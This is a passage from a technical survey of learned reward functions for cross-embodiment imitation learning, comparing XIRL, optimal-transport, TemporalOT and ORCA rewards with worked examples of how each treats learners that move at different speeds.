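The reward now depends mostly on the embedding. In the sweeping task, an agent that has delivered one block often has to leave the zone to fetch another. If the distance to the goal includes the agent's own position, the agent's reward falls when it goes to fetch the next block, much as it does when an agent leaves home on the line.

Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022), in *Learn what matters*, tried to find the relevant parts automatically. Their method, UDIL, works on X-MAGICAL's state vector, a list of positions and distances, and not on images. It collects pairs of states that lie 15 steps apart in the same demonstration, and other pairs drawn at random from all of them. It then looks for an embedding $f$ that best reveals which kind of pair it has been given:

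$$\arg\max_f\; I\big((f(S), f(S'));\, Y\big)$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the two states, $Y$ is the label "real" or "random", and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In practice, they scored each number in the state vector separately and kept the best nine: the horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the zone of each of the three blocks. They dropped the agent's own position because it scored lower.

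Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the method on the gripper and the long stick, training each on demonstrations from the other, with six random seeds and twice the usual training time. In the method's simpler version, the reward was again closeness to the average final state, now measured only on those nine numbers. Both agents came close to the best possible score and clearly outperformed the version of XIRL they used for comparison.

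Franzmeyer and colleagues ran XIRL's code directly on the full state vector, with demonstrations from only one other agent. But XIRL's designers intended it to learn from images of several bodies, because TCC compares them to find what they have in common. The result is therefore weak evidence against XIRL as published, though it is good evidence that a goal distance should measure the blocks and not the agent.

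It answers part of the question about pace. The gripper takes more than twice as long as the long stick to do the task, yet learned it almost perfectly from long-stick demonstrations once the reward no longer depended on time and measured the right things. The method needs a state vector with separate entries for the task and the agent, and Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that applying it to images would take further work.

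To study the same weakness, Kumar and colleagues made a second version of X-MAGICAL that varied the appearance of the scene as well as the positions of the blocks. They then trained the reward in one version and the policy in the other. XIRL's rewards became substantially worse when the videos looked different from the learner's environment.

Kumar and colleagues' own method, GraphIRL, keeps both TCC and the distance to the goal. An object detector draws a box around each object, and the network receives the corners of the boxes and the distances between them instead of pixels. In tests with five seeds and 50 episodes, GraphIRL worked better than XIRL and the older embeddings when the learner's body was held out and the appearance changed, and about as well when the appearance stayed the same. Kumar and colleagues left the matching and the reward almost unchanged, so they had evidently found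 a problem with the input to XIRL's network.

### Demonstrations that fail

TCC also assumes that the demonstrations succeed. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) tested what happens when many fail. They added random actions to policies that could do the sweeping task and collected 600 episodes for each agent, with equal numbers for each count of blocks that reached the zone. They used 200 of these for training and the rest for testing. They learned the rewards from episodes of the gripper, the long stick and the short stick, then used those rewards to train the medium stick.

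With 200 successful demonstrations from each of the three agents, XIRL taught the medium stick to push all the blocks into the zone, and did so better than the true reward. With the mixed demonstrations, the medium stick could not get any block close to the zone.

Mattson and colleagues calculated the goal for the mixed version by averaging only successful states, so the last frames of failed episodes did not put it in the wrong place. The fault therefore lay in the embedding. TCC trains the embedding to match the end of each video to some part of every other video, and the ends of failed episodes can match the ends of successful ones. In one failed episode that the researchers plotted, the learned reward still rose sharply at the end.

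They tried several ways of using human judgements to repair this, with labels that a program generated from the true reward. In the version closest to XIRL, called XIRL-Buckets, the program sorted the videos by quality into 18 groups of 32, and TCC compared only videos from the same group. Another version dropped TCC and learned a reward $\hat r$ from 5,000 comparisons between pairs of videos, using

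$$P(v_i \succ v_j) = \frac{e^{\sum_{s \in v_i} \hat r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s \in v_i} \hat r(s)} + e^{\sum_{s \in v_j} \hat r(s)}}$$

for the probability that video $v_i$ is the better of the two.

The formula sums the reward over all frames, so if $\hat r$ is positive, a longer video gets a higher total than a shorter one of the same quality. The program that generated the labels compared the average reward per step instead, because the long stick's episodes are shorter. The sum and the average can rank two videos differently when one agent takes longer, and the learned reward has to compensate for the difference.

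The researchers also used Kendall's tau to measure how well each reward ranked the 400 test episodes of the medium stick. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Reward | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order | What the medium stick learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful demonstrations | 0.78 | 84% | Pushes in all three blocks |
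| Comparisons between videos | 0.80 | 85% | Much better than XIRL on mixed data |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | 71% | Nearly as good as comparisons |
| XIRL, mixed demonstrations | 0.61 | 75% | No block close to the zone |

XIRL on mixed demonstrations ranked the recorded episodes better than XIRL-Buckets did, yet its reward was useless for training. Training moves a policy toward whatever behavior scores highest, even if it appears in none of the recorded episodes, so one region with too high a reward can be enough to draw the policy there. A time-based reward could also do well on a ranking test and still fail in training, because most pairs of episodes in the test might differ in more obvious ways than timing.

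Policies trained on the reward from comparisons pushed as many blocks as they could into the zone at once, and the reward gave little incentive for anything after the second block. This is also reward misspecification, but time-based matching didn't cause it. No people supplied labels, so the experiments don't show how well these repairs would work with human labeling mistakes. Neither repair matched XIRL with successful demonstrations.

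### Later benchmarks and the question of route

Recent research on learning across bodies has used other tests. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) introduces *RoboCasa-X*, a simulation benchmark that covers diverse scenes and manipulation tasks with several robots. It evaluates policies that copy actions, so it doesn't test whether a learned reward misleads an agent. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) does test a reward, on simulated control tasks that vary either the colours or the agent's body. Its method translates the learner's observations into the demonstrator's domain, then rewards the learner according to the likelihood that a model trained on the demonstrator's videos assigns to the result.

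That reward outperformed the alternatives in the study. It has no time index, but it may still depend on pace. A model trained only on a fast demonstrator would presumably assign a low probability to a slow learner's next frame, much as the classifier in Takebayashi and colleagues' experiment could distinguish agents by their speed.

Even when distance to the goal works as intended, it measures only the agent's progress. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, argue that rewards based on progress can't express preferences about how an agent does a task, such as avoiding part of the workspace. A time-index reward penalises a detour through the wrong area, but it also penalises lateness. Tian and colleagues instead compare whole videos by optimal transport, which matches sets of frames, in an embedding they train on people's rankings. In simulation,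 including on X-MAGICAL, the reward transferred to a body that was not in the embedding's training data.

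## Matching frames by optimal transport within a time window

Tian and colleagues compared whole videos by optimal transport (OT), and others use it to find human videos that resemble a robot's. OT can also score each step of a learner's episode against a demonstration. It matches frames by what they show, regardless of when they occur, so a learner that is uniformly slower need not lose reward for being late. But it ignores the order of the frames. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restores part of the order by letting a frame match only frames from around the same time. That restriction relies on the two agents moving at similar speeds, much as the time-index reward does.

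### A reward from the cheapest match

OT finds how to turn one distribution into another with the least work. In their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) compare this to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. Here the two piles are the learner's and the demonstrator's trajectories. Each of the learner's $T$ frames holds $1/T$ of the sand, and each of the demonstrator's $T_E$ frames must receive $1/T_E$ of it.

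The costs $c(x_i, y_j)$ between every learner frame $x_i$ and every demonstrator frame $y_j$ form the cost matrix. A transport plan $\mu$ is a matrix of the same size, whose entry $\mu_{ij}$ is the amount of sand that goes from $x_i$ to $y_j$. The best plan solves

$$\min_{\mu \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \mu_{ij}\, c(x_i, y_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \mu_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}, \qquad \sum_i \mu_{ij} = \frac{1}{T_E}$$

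With $\mu^*$ for that plan, the reward at the learner's step $i$ is

$$r_i = -\sum_j \mu^*_{ij}\, c(x_i, y_j)$$

so the rewards of an episode add up to minus the total cost. In robot learning, $c$ is usually one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. Most systems also add an entropy term, which spreads the sand a little more evenly and allows a fast method, the Sinkhorn algorithm, to find the plan.

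As with DTW, the calculation needs the finished episode. Fu and colleagues point out that two episodes that begin with identical states and actions can earn different rewards for those steps, because the plan depends on everything that follows. Most reinforcement learning algorithms, however, assume that the reward for an action in a given state is fixed.

### Slow learners on the line

In the line example, the demonstrator passes through 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, so two fifths of its frames are at 0, two fifths at 2 and one fifth at 4. The table gives the OT cost of matching the learner's nine frames to the demonstrator's, using absolute distance and no entropy term. One column uses only those five demonstrator frames, and the other adds the four frames in which the demonstrator waits at home.

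| The learner turns back at | OT cost, recording without the wait | OT cost, recording with the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never moves) | 8/5 (1.60) | 8/9 (0.89) |
| 1 | 67/45 (1.49) | 7/9 (0.78) |
| 2 | 52/45 (1.16) | 4/9 (0.44) |
| 3 | 3/5 (0.60) | 1/3 (0.33) |
| 4 (does the task) | 4/9 (0.44) | 8/9 (0.89) |

Without the wait, doing the task has the lowest transport cost of the five behaviours, even though the learner takes twice as long as the demonstrator. OT compares the share of time spent at each place, so following the same route at a constant fraction of the demonstrator's speed adds nothing to the cost. The remaining cost of 4/9 comes from the coarse recording and disappears if the designer fills in the demonstrator's halfway positions.

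The wait changes the share of frames spent at each position. The demonstrator now spends six of its nine frames at 0, and a learner that is travelling the whole time can't match that. Doing the task has the same transport cost as never moving, and turning back at 3 has the lowest. Like proportional mapping, OT tolerates a slower learner only if someone trims the recording to the task. An uneven pace changes the shares in the same way.

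### The missing order

Zhu and colleagues describe OT on single frames as a "bag-of-states" view, because it records which states occurred but not when. Fu and colleagues give a minimal example. The demonstrator stays at $o_1$ for two frames and then moves to $o_2$, producing the sequence $(o_1, o_1, o_2)$. A learner that moves to $o_2$ and comes straight back produces $(o_1, o_2, o_1)$. Both sequences contain two copies of $o_1$ and one of $o_2$, so the plan matches every frame to an identical one and the cost is 0. The learner gets a perfect score even though it finishes in the wrong place.

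The same thing happens on the line. A learner that moves slowly outward through 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 visits the same positions as the task requires, equally often, but never returns to 0. Its OT cost is the same as for doing the task. A learner can even lower the OT cost by waiting where the demonstrator has more of its frames. The path 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 also ends at the object, and its OT cost against the recording without the wait is 2/9, half that of doing the task. Plain OT is therefore still a misspecified reward by the standard of this report's worked example, though no longer because of lateness.

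### Context and a window

Fu and colleagues' method, TemporalOT, changes both the costs and the matches that the plan may use. To calculate the cost of matching two frames, it averages over the frames that follow them:

$$\hat c(x_i, y_j) = \frac{1}{k_c} \sum_{h=0}^{k_c-1} c(x_{i+h}, y_{j+h})$$

The context length $k_c$ was 3 in the experiments. Context helps distinguish moments that look alike but lead to different things, such as passing position 2 on the way out and on the way back. It also reintroduces step-by-step matching on a small scale, since it compares the following frames in order. The slow learner's first three frames on the line are at positions 0, 1, 2 and the demonstrator's are at 0, 2, 4, so their opening frames match perfectly on their own but have an average gap of 1 with context. At ordinary video rates, three frames cover so little movement that this hardly matters.

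The other change is a mask $M$, which permits a match only within $k_m$ steps:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |i-j| \le k_m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both trajectories now have $T$ frames, and the plan solves

$$\min_{\mu \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,\mu_{ij}\, \hat c(x_i, y_j) - \varepsilon H(M \odot \mu)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, $\varepsilon$ is its weight and $M \odot \mu$ is the plan with every entry outside the window set to zero. The rows and columns of $M \odot \mu$ each have to add up to $1/T$. The paper prints this constraint for $\mu$ itself, which would let a plan hide its sand outside the window for free, but its solution of the problem applies it to the masked plan.

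Two settings of the window turn TemporalOT into rewards that are already familiar. Take a context length of 1 and no entropy term, so that $\hat c = c$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. If $k_m = 0$, each frame may match only the demonstrator's frame at the same step. Each row of the masked plan then has a single entry, which must be $1/T$, and the reward is

$$r_i = -\frac{1}{T}\, c(x_i, y_i)$$

This is the time-index reward divided by the length of the episode. If $k_m$ is $T-1$ or more, the window allows every match and the reward is the plain OT reward. A narrower window therefore makes the method rely more on the time index, much as a narrower Sakoe-Chiba band does in DTW.

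### What the window does at different speeds

Suppose first that a designer stretches the demonstration on the line to the learner's length by filling in the halfway positions. Doing the task then has a transport cost of 0 at any window width. For the learner that crawls outward and never returns, the transport cost is 14/9 when $k_m = 0$ and falls to 0 only when the window reaches 7 steps. A moderate window thus prevents the learner from leaving out the return, as long as the two agents reach each stage of the task at roughly the same time.

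Without stretching, both trajectories have nine frames because the recording includes the wait. Widening the window from 0 to 3 steps lowers the transport cost of doing the task from 14/9 to 8/9, and further widening has no effect. Turning back at 2 has a cost of 4/9 at every width. No width makes doing the task the best behaviour, because time-index matching and plain OT both rank it below turning back.

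Fu and colleagues explicitly assume that the learner moves at a speed similar to the demonstrator's. They used a window of 10 steps in episodes that mostly lasted 125. A learner at half the demonstrator's speed falls more than 10 steps behind after step 20. Over the whole 125 steps, the window allows for a constant speed difference of only about 8 per cent. Critics also object that a window doesn't make the learner cover every step of the demonstration.

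### Nine tasks with similar speeds

The team tested TemporalOT on nine tasks from Meta-world, a benchmark in which a simulated arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects. The arm learned each task from two video demonstrations, and the goal's position changed between episodes. A network trained on ordinary photographs embedded the images. Each result is an average over five random seeds, and an episode counted as a success only if the task was solved at the episode's last step.

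The comparison included plain OT with two discount factors (0.9 did better) and Automatic Discount Scheduling (ADS). ADS also uses an OT reward, but it adjusts the discount factor as the learner progresses so that the learner picks up early behaviour first.

| Task | Plain OT, discount 0.9 | ADS | TemporalOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tasks | 35.5% | 35.9% | 61.1% |
| Stick-push | 48.8% | 20.0% | 97.6% |
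| Basketball | 76.6% | 42.2% | 94.4% |
| Door-lock | 2.8% | 3.2% | 33.4% |
| Push | 7.0% | 17.2% | 8.4% |

The average gain is large, but it varies between tasks. On push, TemporalOT did worse than ADS. On door-lock it did far better than the other OT rewards, but an agent rewarded only for success reached 86.2 per cent, so the arm could do the task. Removing either the context or the window worsened the results. The window mattered more for opening a door and the context for pushing with a stick, so timing doesn't account for the whole improvement.

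Some failures were unrelated to timing. In a task where the arm had to put a brown block into a hole, it copied the demonstrated movement and ended in the right place, but without the block. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the block's colour, which was so close to the table's that the embedding probably left it out, a problem that better matching in time can't fix.

These gains are weak evidence of how the method handles unequal speeds, since it assumes equal speeds and the main experiments didn't vary them. In a further test, Fu and colleagues made faster demonstrations by keeping only every second, third or fourth frame. On the basketball task, success fell from 94.4 per cent at the original speed to 91.8 at double speed, 77.2 at triple speed and 43.8 at quadruple speed, where the standard deviation was 29.5 points.

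The loss at double speed may be small because the learner sped up, rather than because the window handles a difference in pace. Unlike in the line example, nothing in the test kept the learner slower than the demonstrator. Fu and colleagues attribute the larger losses to the frames that the faster recordings leave out, which is plausible, but the difference in pace may also have contributed. They don't report results for plain OT at these speeds, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

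They also tried a window that follows the learner. Among the demonstrator frames no later than the current step, it is centred on the one with the lowest cost for the current learner frame. This suits a learner that has fallen behind, because the right match is an earlier frame, but the window can't reach far enough forward for a learner that is ahead. The moving window did slightly better than the fixed one in their tests. It would be the natural version to try on a slower robot.

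### How much of the method is necessary

*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2026) tests whether a reward needs OT. It compares plain OT and TemporalOT with two simpler rules. Min-Dist rewards closeness to the nearest frame anywhere in the demonstration. Seg-Match divides the demonstration into as many consecutive segments as the learner has frames, and compares the learner's frame $t$ with the closest frame in segment $t$.

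On the same nine Meta-world tasks, again with two demonstrations and five seeds, the average success rates were:

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Min-Dist | 0% |
| Plain OT | 43.5% |
| Seg-Match | 45.9% |
| Seg-Match with smoothed rewards | 48.8% |
| TemporalOT | 50.0% |

The line example shows why Min-Dist fails. The demonstrator starts at 0, so a learner that never moves is always at distance 0 from some demonstrator frame. Plain OT at least requires the learner to match the other frames too.

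All episodes in the benchmark have the same length, so each segment in Seg-Match contains a single frame and the rule is exactly the time-index reward. It beat plain OT on all nine tasks, though mostly by small margins. This is the most direct evidence so far that matching by time step works well when speeds are comparable, which Dong and colleagues also assume. Smoothing spreads each reward over neighbouring steps and steadies learning, but it does not change the matches.

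TemporalOT's lead over plain OT was 6 points in Dong and colleagues' experiments and 26 in Fu and colleagues'. About three quarters of the 6-point lead came from two tasks, door-lock and basketball, on which plain OT varied widely between seeds. The two leads aren't strictly comparable, because Dong and colleagues measured distances between states rather than image embeddings and averaged the last four evaluations. Still, the benefit of a window seems to depend considerably on the set-up, even when agents work at similar speeds.

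Seg-Match stretches time only for a learner that is faster than the demonstrator, and such a learner could have slowed down anyway. If the demonstration is longer than the learner's episode, each learner frame gets a segment from the same fraction of the recording, roughly as in proportional mapping. If the demonstration is shorter, the segments run out, and the rule compares all remaining learner frames with the demonstrator's last one. For the slow learner on the line, this produces the original time-index reward, which favours turning back at 2.

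Dong and colleagues also trained policies on fixed collections of past episodes, where the choice of reward mattered less. With a strong, well-tuned learning algorithm, all four rules performed about equally on nine simulated locomotion datasets. But as the number of demonstrations increased to 20, the rules without timing got worse, while Seg-Match and TemporalOT maintained their performance. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a state may lie close to several demonstrations at different stages of the task. A reward that ignores timing must distinguish those stages some other way.

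### Matching a short stretch of the past

One such way, used in *ReGIL* (Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026), is to reward a robot at each step by comparing its recent frames with part of a single demonstration. The method first finds the demonstrator frames that look most like the current image and takes the latest of them as a limit. It then uses a form of DTW to align the robot's recent history with any stretch of the demonstration up to that limit, and the reward is minus the average alignment cost. The stretch can start anywhere, and the warping allows for local differences in pace, so the reward does not depend on a shared clock or future frames.

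Like the moving DTW window, it would give the highest possible reward at every step to a learner that never moves along the line. Choosing the latest similar frame doesn't help, because the limit restricts where the match can be but doesn't reward the learner for getting further.

ReGIL gets round this by having the robot replay the demonstrator's actions from the matched point early in training. The robot stores any episodes that succeed and learns partly by copying them. This requires recorded actions that the robot can carry out, so it wouldn't work with a video of a human hand. On a real arm with three tasks and fixed targets, the full method and a version that only copied the stored successes both scored 96.7 per cent. With varying targets, the full method scored 80.0 per cent and the copying version 68.3, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.144$).

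Zhang and colleagues also replaced their reward with TemporalOT's and kept the rest of the system the same. Their own reward did better on Meta-world tasks and about equally well on LIBERO, a benchmark with longer tasks. They didn't vary the demonstrator's speed, so it is unclear whether tolerance of different speeds affected these results.

### Choosing among several segments

Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, apply OT to short stretches on both sides. The learner moves for 32 steps, and the algorithm draws eight stretches of the same length at random from the expert recordings. It calculates an OT cost $\ell_k$ for each and gives stretch $k$ the weight

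$$w_k = \frac{e^{-\ell_k/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell_j/\beta}}$$

where a small $\beta$ concentrates the weight on the cheapest stretch. The reward comes from the weighted costs. The method also sends gradients through a simulator whose physics is differentiable, and a learned estimate of later rewards makes up for the short horizon.

In a separate test of the matching, the researchers started from an expert stretch about half a gait cycle out of step and added seven random alternatives. Of the eight, the stretch with the lowest transport cost was at a compatible point in the cycle in 46 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the simulated body, and the average phase error fell by a factor of about three to five. Random candidates can therefore correct a wrong starting point reasonably often.

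This test covered wrong starting points but not wrong speeds, because all the stretches came from experts moving at their own pace. A learner that walked at half speed would complete only half as much of the cycle in 32 steps, so no 32-step expert stretch would match it. As in Takebayashi and colleagues' experiment, the method also compares pairs of consecutive states, which encode speed. Cândido Ramos and colleagues tested it only on walking, running and hopping, which are repetitive. They note that a good local match doesn't ensure that the learner completes all parts of a longer task in order.

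### Leaving some frames unmatched

The frames spent waiting on the line cause trouble because OT has to match all of them. Zhu and colleagues describe two variants that relax this requirement. Partial OT moves only a chosen share of the mass, and unbalanced OT allows the totals to differ from the prescribed ones but penalizes the difference. They recommend such variants for demonstrations that contain outliers or cover only part of a task, and list handling mismatched mass among the field's open problems.

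The example on the line shows why this is hard. If the plan moves only five ninths of the mass for the recording with the wait, a learner that does the task has a total matching distance of zero, because its frames at 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0 each have an exact match. But so does a learner that never moves, since the plan can match five of its frames at 0 to five of the demonstrator's and leave out every frame that involves the object.

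## Rewarding every step of the demonstration in order

A reward can avoid the failure of partial matching by ignoring only learner frames and requiring the learner to reach everything in the demonstration. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a reward, called ORCA (ordered coverage alignment). It treats each frame of the demonstration video as a subgoal. The learner must reach the subgoals in order, but can do so at any time.

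Huey and colleagues argue that TemporalOT's time window can't be set well when the learner and the demonstration move at different speeds. A window of 2 steps restricts the match too much and leads to slow, shaky motion. A window of 10 steps is too wide to keep the frames in order, and neither width requires the learner to cover every subgoal. In Fu and colleagues' own tests, where the speeds were similar, a medium window worked best and a small one made learning harder.

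### How the reward is calculated

ORCA starts from the distance $d$ between the embeddings of the learner's frame $o_t$ and the demonstrator's frame $\tilde o_j$, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

$$P_{t,j} = e^{-\lambda d(o_t, \tilde o_j)}$$

Huey and colleagues interpret this as the probability that the learner is at subgoal $j$ at time $t$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly it falls with distance. A second table, $C$, tracks how well the learner has covered the first $j$ subgoals, in order, by time $t$:

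$$C_{t,j} = \max\{C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\}$$

The first option keeps the learner's coverage from the previous step, so pausing or wandering off doesn't reduce it. The second multiplies the current frame's closeness to subgoal $j$ by the coverage of all earlier subgoals. The coverage of an empty list of subgoals is 1, and before the learner's first frame, the coverage of any non-empty list is 0.

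With $\tilde T$ for the number of demonstrator frames, the reward is

$$R_t = C_{t,\tilde T-1}\,P_{t,\tilde T}$$

The learner must therefore have covered every frame before the last frame and be close to the last one now. Using $C_{t,\tilde T}$ instead would let it keep the full reward after reaching the final state and leaving.

Huey and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three learner frames and two demonstrator frames. The learner's distances from the two demonstrator frames are 0 and 2 at first, then 1 and 1, and finally 2 and 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the tables are:

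| Learner frame | $P$, subgoal 1 | $P$, subgoal 2 | $C$, subgoal 1 | $C$, subgoal 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the second frame, the learner has moved away from subgoal 1, but its coverage of that subgoal stays at 1.00 because it was there before. The reward at that frame is $1.00 \times 0.37$. At the third frame, the learner is at subgoal 2 and has already covered subgoal 1, so it gets the maximum reward.

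ORCA fills in a grid, as DTW does. DTW adds a distance for every learner frame, but ORCA adds no penalty for learner frames it doesn't use. Each row of ORCA's grid depends only on the learner's past, so a designer can calculate the reward while the episode is still running, which isn't possible with OT.

### The slow learner does the whole task

On the line, the subgoals are the demonstrator's positions 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, and the slower learner has 8 steps. The table shows the learner's rewards with $\lambda = 1$.

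| The learner turns back at | Reward at step 4 | Total, steps 0 to 7 | Total, steps 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never moves) | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.95 | 1.32 |
| 4 (does the task) | 0.002 | 0.55 | 1.55 |

Over the full episode, doing the task earns the most reward. Turning back at 2, the best behaviour under the time index, earns less than half as much. It leaves the learner 2 units short of the object, which multiplies every later reward by $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, however long the learner then waits at home. The learner that crawled outward and never returned, which plain OT did not distinguish from a successful one, now earns only 0.06.

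Huey and colleagues say they have proved that ORCA enforces both order and coverage. This is easy to see for a single step, because the reward is a product of closeness values, one for each subgoal, and can reach 1 only if the learner has matched every subgoal exactly and in order. But reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over many steps, and several mediocre rewards can add up to more than one perfect reward.

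### Short episodes and heavy discounting

Halfway through the episode, the successful learner has just touched the object and earns almost nothing, because it is at its farthest point from home. The learner that turned back at 2 is already home and earns 0.135 at every step. The successful learner does not match that reward per step until step 6, and most of its total comes from the reward of 1 at step 8. If the episode stops one step early, the successful learner's total is 0.55, compared with 0.61 for turning back at 2 and 0.95 for turning back at 3.

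An episode therefore has to be long enough for the learner to finish the task with some time left over. Each extra step at home earns 1 after the full task and 0.37 after turning back at 3, so every additional step widens the gap by 0.63. This requirement is easier to meet than the proportional mapping's, because the designer needs only an upper limit on how long the learner will take.

Discounting has a similar effect to a short episode. With a discount factor below about 0.83, turning back at 3 beats doing the task in 8 steps. If the episode never ended and both learners waited at home, the threshold would still be about 0.60. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler case of the same conflict, a fork with a small early reward on one branch and a large late one on the other, where the preferred branch switches at a discount factor of 0.5. In a robot task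 that takes 50 steps, a factor of 0.9 reduces a final reward to half a per cent of its value, while a factor of 0.99 leaves 61 per cent.

This makes ORCA awkward to combine with ADS, which starts with a low discount factor. Liu, Dong and colleagues designed ADS (*Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, 2023) after watching a simulated arm sweep a basketball out of view and carry an empty gripper to the basket. Rewards for resembling the later frames had discouraged the arm from practising the grasp. Their schedule sets the discount factor to $0.2^{1/k}$ once the learner can follow the first $k$ steps. A learner on the line that had mastered four steps would therefore train with a factor of 0.67, and at that value ORCA's reward would favour turning back.

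ORCA addresses the basketball problem differently, by making a missed grasp lower every later reward. An agent that copies the later frames with an empty gripper therefore receives less reward, provided the embedding captures the ball.

### Small mismatches multiply

In the 8-step episode, turning back at 3 earns more than doing the task once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.74, because the penalty for missing the object by one unit becomes too small. The recording still needs trimming. If it includes the four steps the demonstrator spent waiting at home, doing the task earns 1.01 and turning back at 3 earns 1.11, because the successful learner no longer gets much credit for being on its way home. Adding one step to the end of the episode reverses the order in this case too.

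A high $\lambda$ also causes a problem, because it can make every reward tiny. Suppose a recording has 100 frames and a robot with a different body can never get closer than 0.05 to any of them. With $\lambda = 1$, its reward can't exceed $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. Shrinking the reward for all behaviours by the same factor doesn't change which is best, but it leaves a weak signal to learn from.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *TimeRewarder* after testing ORCA against their own method, which predicts how far apart in time two frames are. In their simulated manipulation experiments, ORCA could outperform ADS, but its results varied strongly from task to task. They blame the multiplication, which penalises long matches, and also say that ORCA allows frames to be skipped without penalty. The second claim is right only for learner frames. One learner frame can cover several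 demonstrator frames in a row, but each demonstrator frame still contributes its own distance to the product, so skipping them avoids a penalty only where the embedding can't tell them apart. The experiments varied where the robot and objects started, not the demonstrator's speed, and the researchers weren't neutral judges because they had designed a rival method.

Huey and colleagues report that ORCA beat the rewards they compared it with, whether the demonstration was faster than the learner, slower, or equally fast. They tested it on Meta-world and humanoid tasks, and report the same advantage with several demonstrations. They also say that traditional methods fail, in theory and in practice, when the demonstration runs at a different speed. This is a bit too strong in general, since TemporalOT lost little on the basketball task when the demonstration ran at double speed. The claim fits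 the line better, where the learner can't speed up.

A faster learner may still have reason to slow down. If the demonstrator on the line moves 1 unit per step and the learner moves 2, a learner at full speed skips every second subgoal. It misses four subgoals by 1 unit each, so it earns only $e^{-4}$, or 0.018, per step at home, when it could earn 1 by moving at the demonstrator's pace. Keeping fewer frames of the demonstration helps. If the subgoals are 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, the fast learner can reach them all exactly. A higher camera frame rate doesn't help, because the learner misses each skipped frame by less but skips proportionally more of them.

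### The same state can earn different rewards

A learner standing at home near the end of the episode earns 1 if it has done the task, 0.135 if it turned back at position 2 and 0.0003 if it never moved. Its position is the same in all three cases, so ORCA's reward, like OT's, isn't Markovian, meaning it depends on more than the current state and action. A policy that receives only the position can't predict the reward, and at position 2 it can't determine whether to go on to the object or return home.

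*Reward machines* are a general remedy for rewards that depend on history. A reward machine is a small automaton that changes state when certain events happen, such as the agent picking up a tool. *Reward Machines* (2020) explains that a reward that depends on history when defined over the environment's state alone becomes Markovian once the automaton's state is included. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes the corresponding policy, which takes both states as inputs.

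For ORCA, the natural addition to the policy's input is the current row of $C$. The next row depends only on this one and the next frame, so the current row contains all the past information needed to compute the reward. In the line example, it would be enough to tell the policy whether the agent has touched the object. The full row has one number per video frame, so for a long video a designer might prefer to supply a shorter summary.

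### A different route or order

ORCA ignores surplus learner frames, so it handles one difference in route that DTW could not. If the demonstrator delivers three objects at once and the learner carries them one at a time, the learner is not penalized for the frames in which it has delivered only one or two. The learner's reward per step rises with each delivery, from 0.05 to 0.14, 0.37 and finally 1.

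Coverage still causes trouble in the reverse case, where the demonstrator carries the objects one at a time and the learner can carry all three together. Counts of 1 and 2 are now subgoals, and the learner misses each by 1, so its reward after finishing is $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. It would earn a higher reward by making three trips. Coverage rewards the learner as if every state in the video were necessary, including those that only reflect the demonstrator's limitations.

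Doing the steps in a different order can reduce the reward just as much. *TaPeR* (Röfer, Stepanova and Valada, 2026) gives the example of an electronic device whose battery and circuit board can be installed in either order, as long as both are in before the enclosure closes. Suppose the state records which of these three assembly steps are complete, and the distance between two states is the number of steps on which they differ. If the demonstrator starts with the battery and the learner with the board, the learner never passes through the state with only the battery installed. Its closest state is at distance 1, so it earns 0.37 per timestep for a finished device.

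A learner that follows the demonstrated order but never closes the enclosure also earns 0.37 per step, because it has covered everything else and is a distance of 1 from the final state. ORCA would therefore give a correct device and an unfinished one the same reward per step, and the learner with the unfinished device would start earning it one step sooner. Following the demonstrated order to the end still earns the most, so the tie matters mainly when the learner can't follow that order or finds it much harder.

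The fault lies in treating the video as a single chain of requirements. Röfer and colleagues instead estimate from a few demonstrations which steps must precede which others. An older paper, *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), bases the reward on the number of subgoals reached so far. Its experiments used a fixed order, but according to the paper, a partial order would be easy to allow and would only require counting differently. The equivalent change to ORCA would be to track sets of completed subgoals instead of a position in the video. That is manageable for three assembly steps but not for hundreds of frames, because the number of possible sets can grow exponentially.

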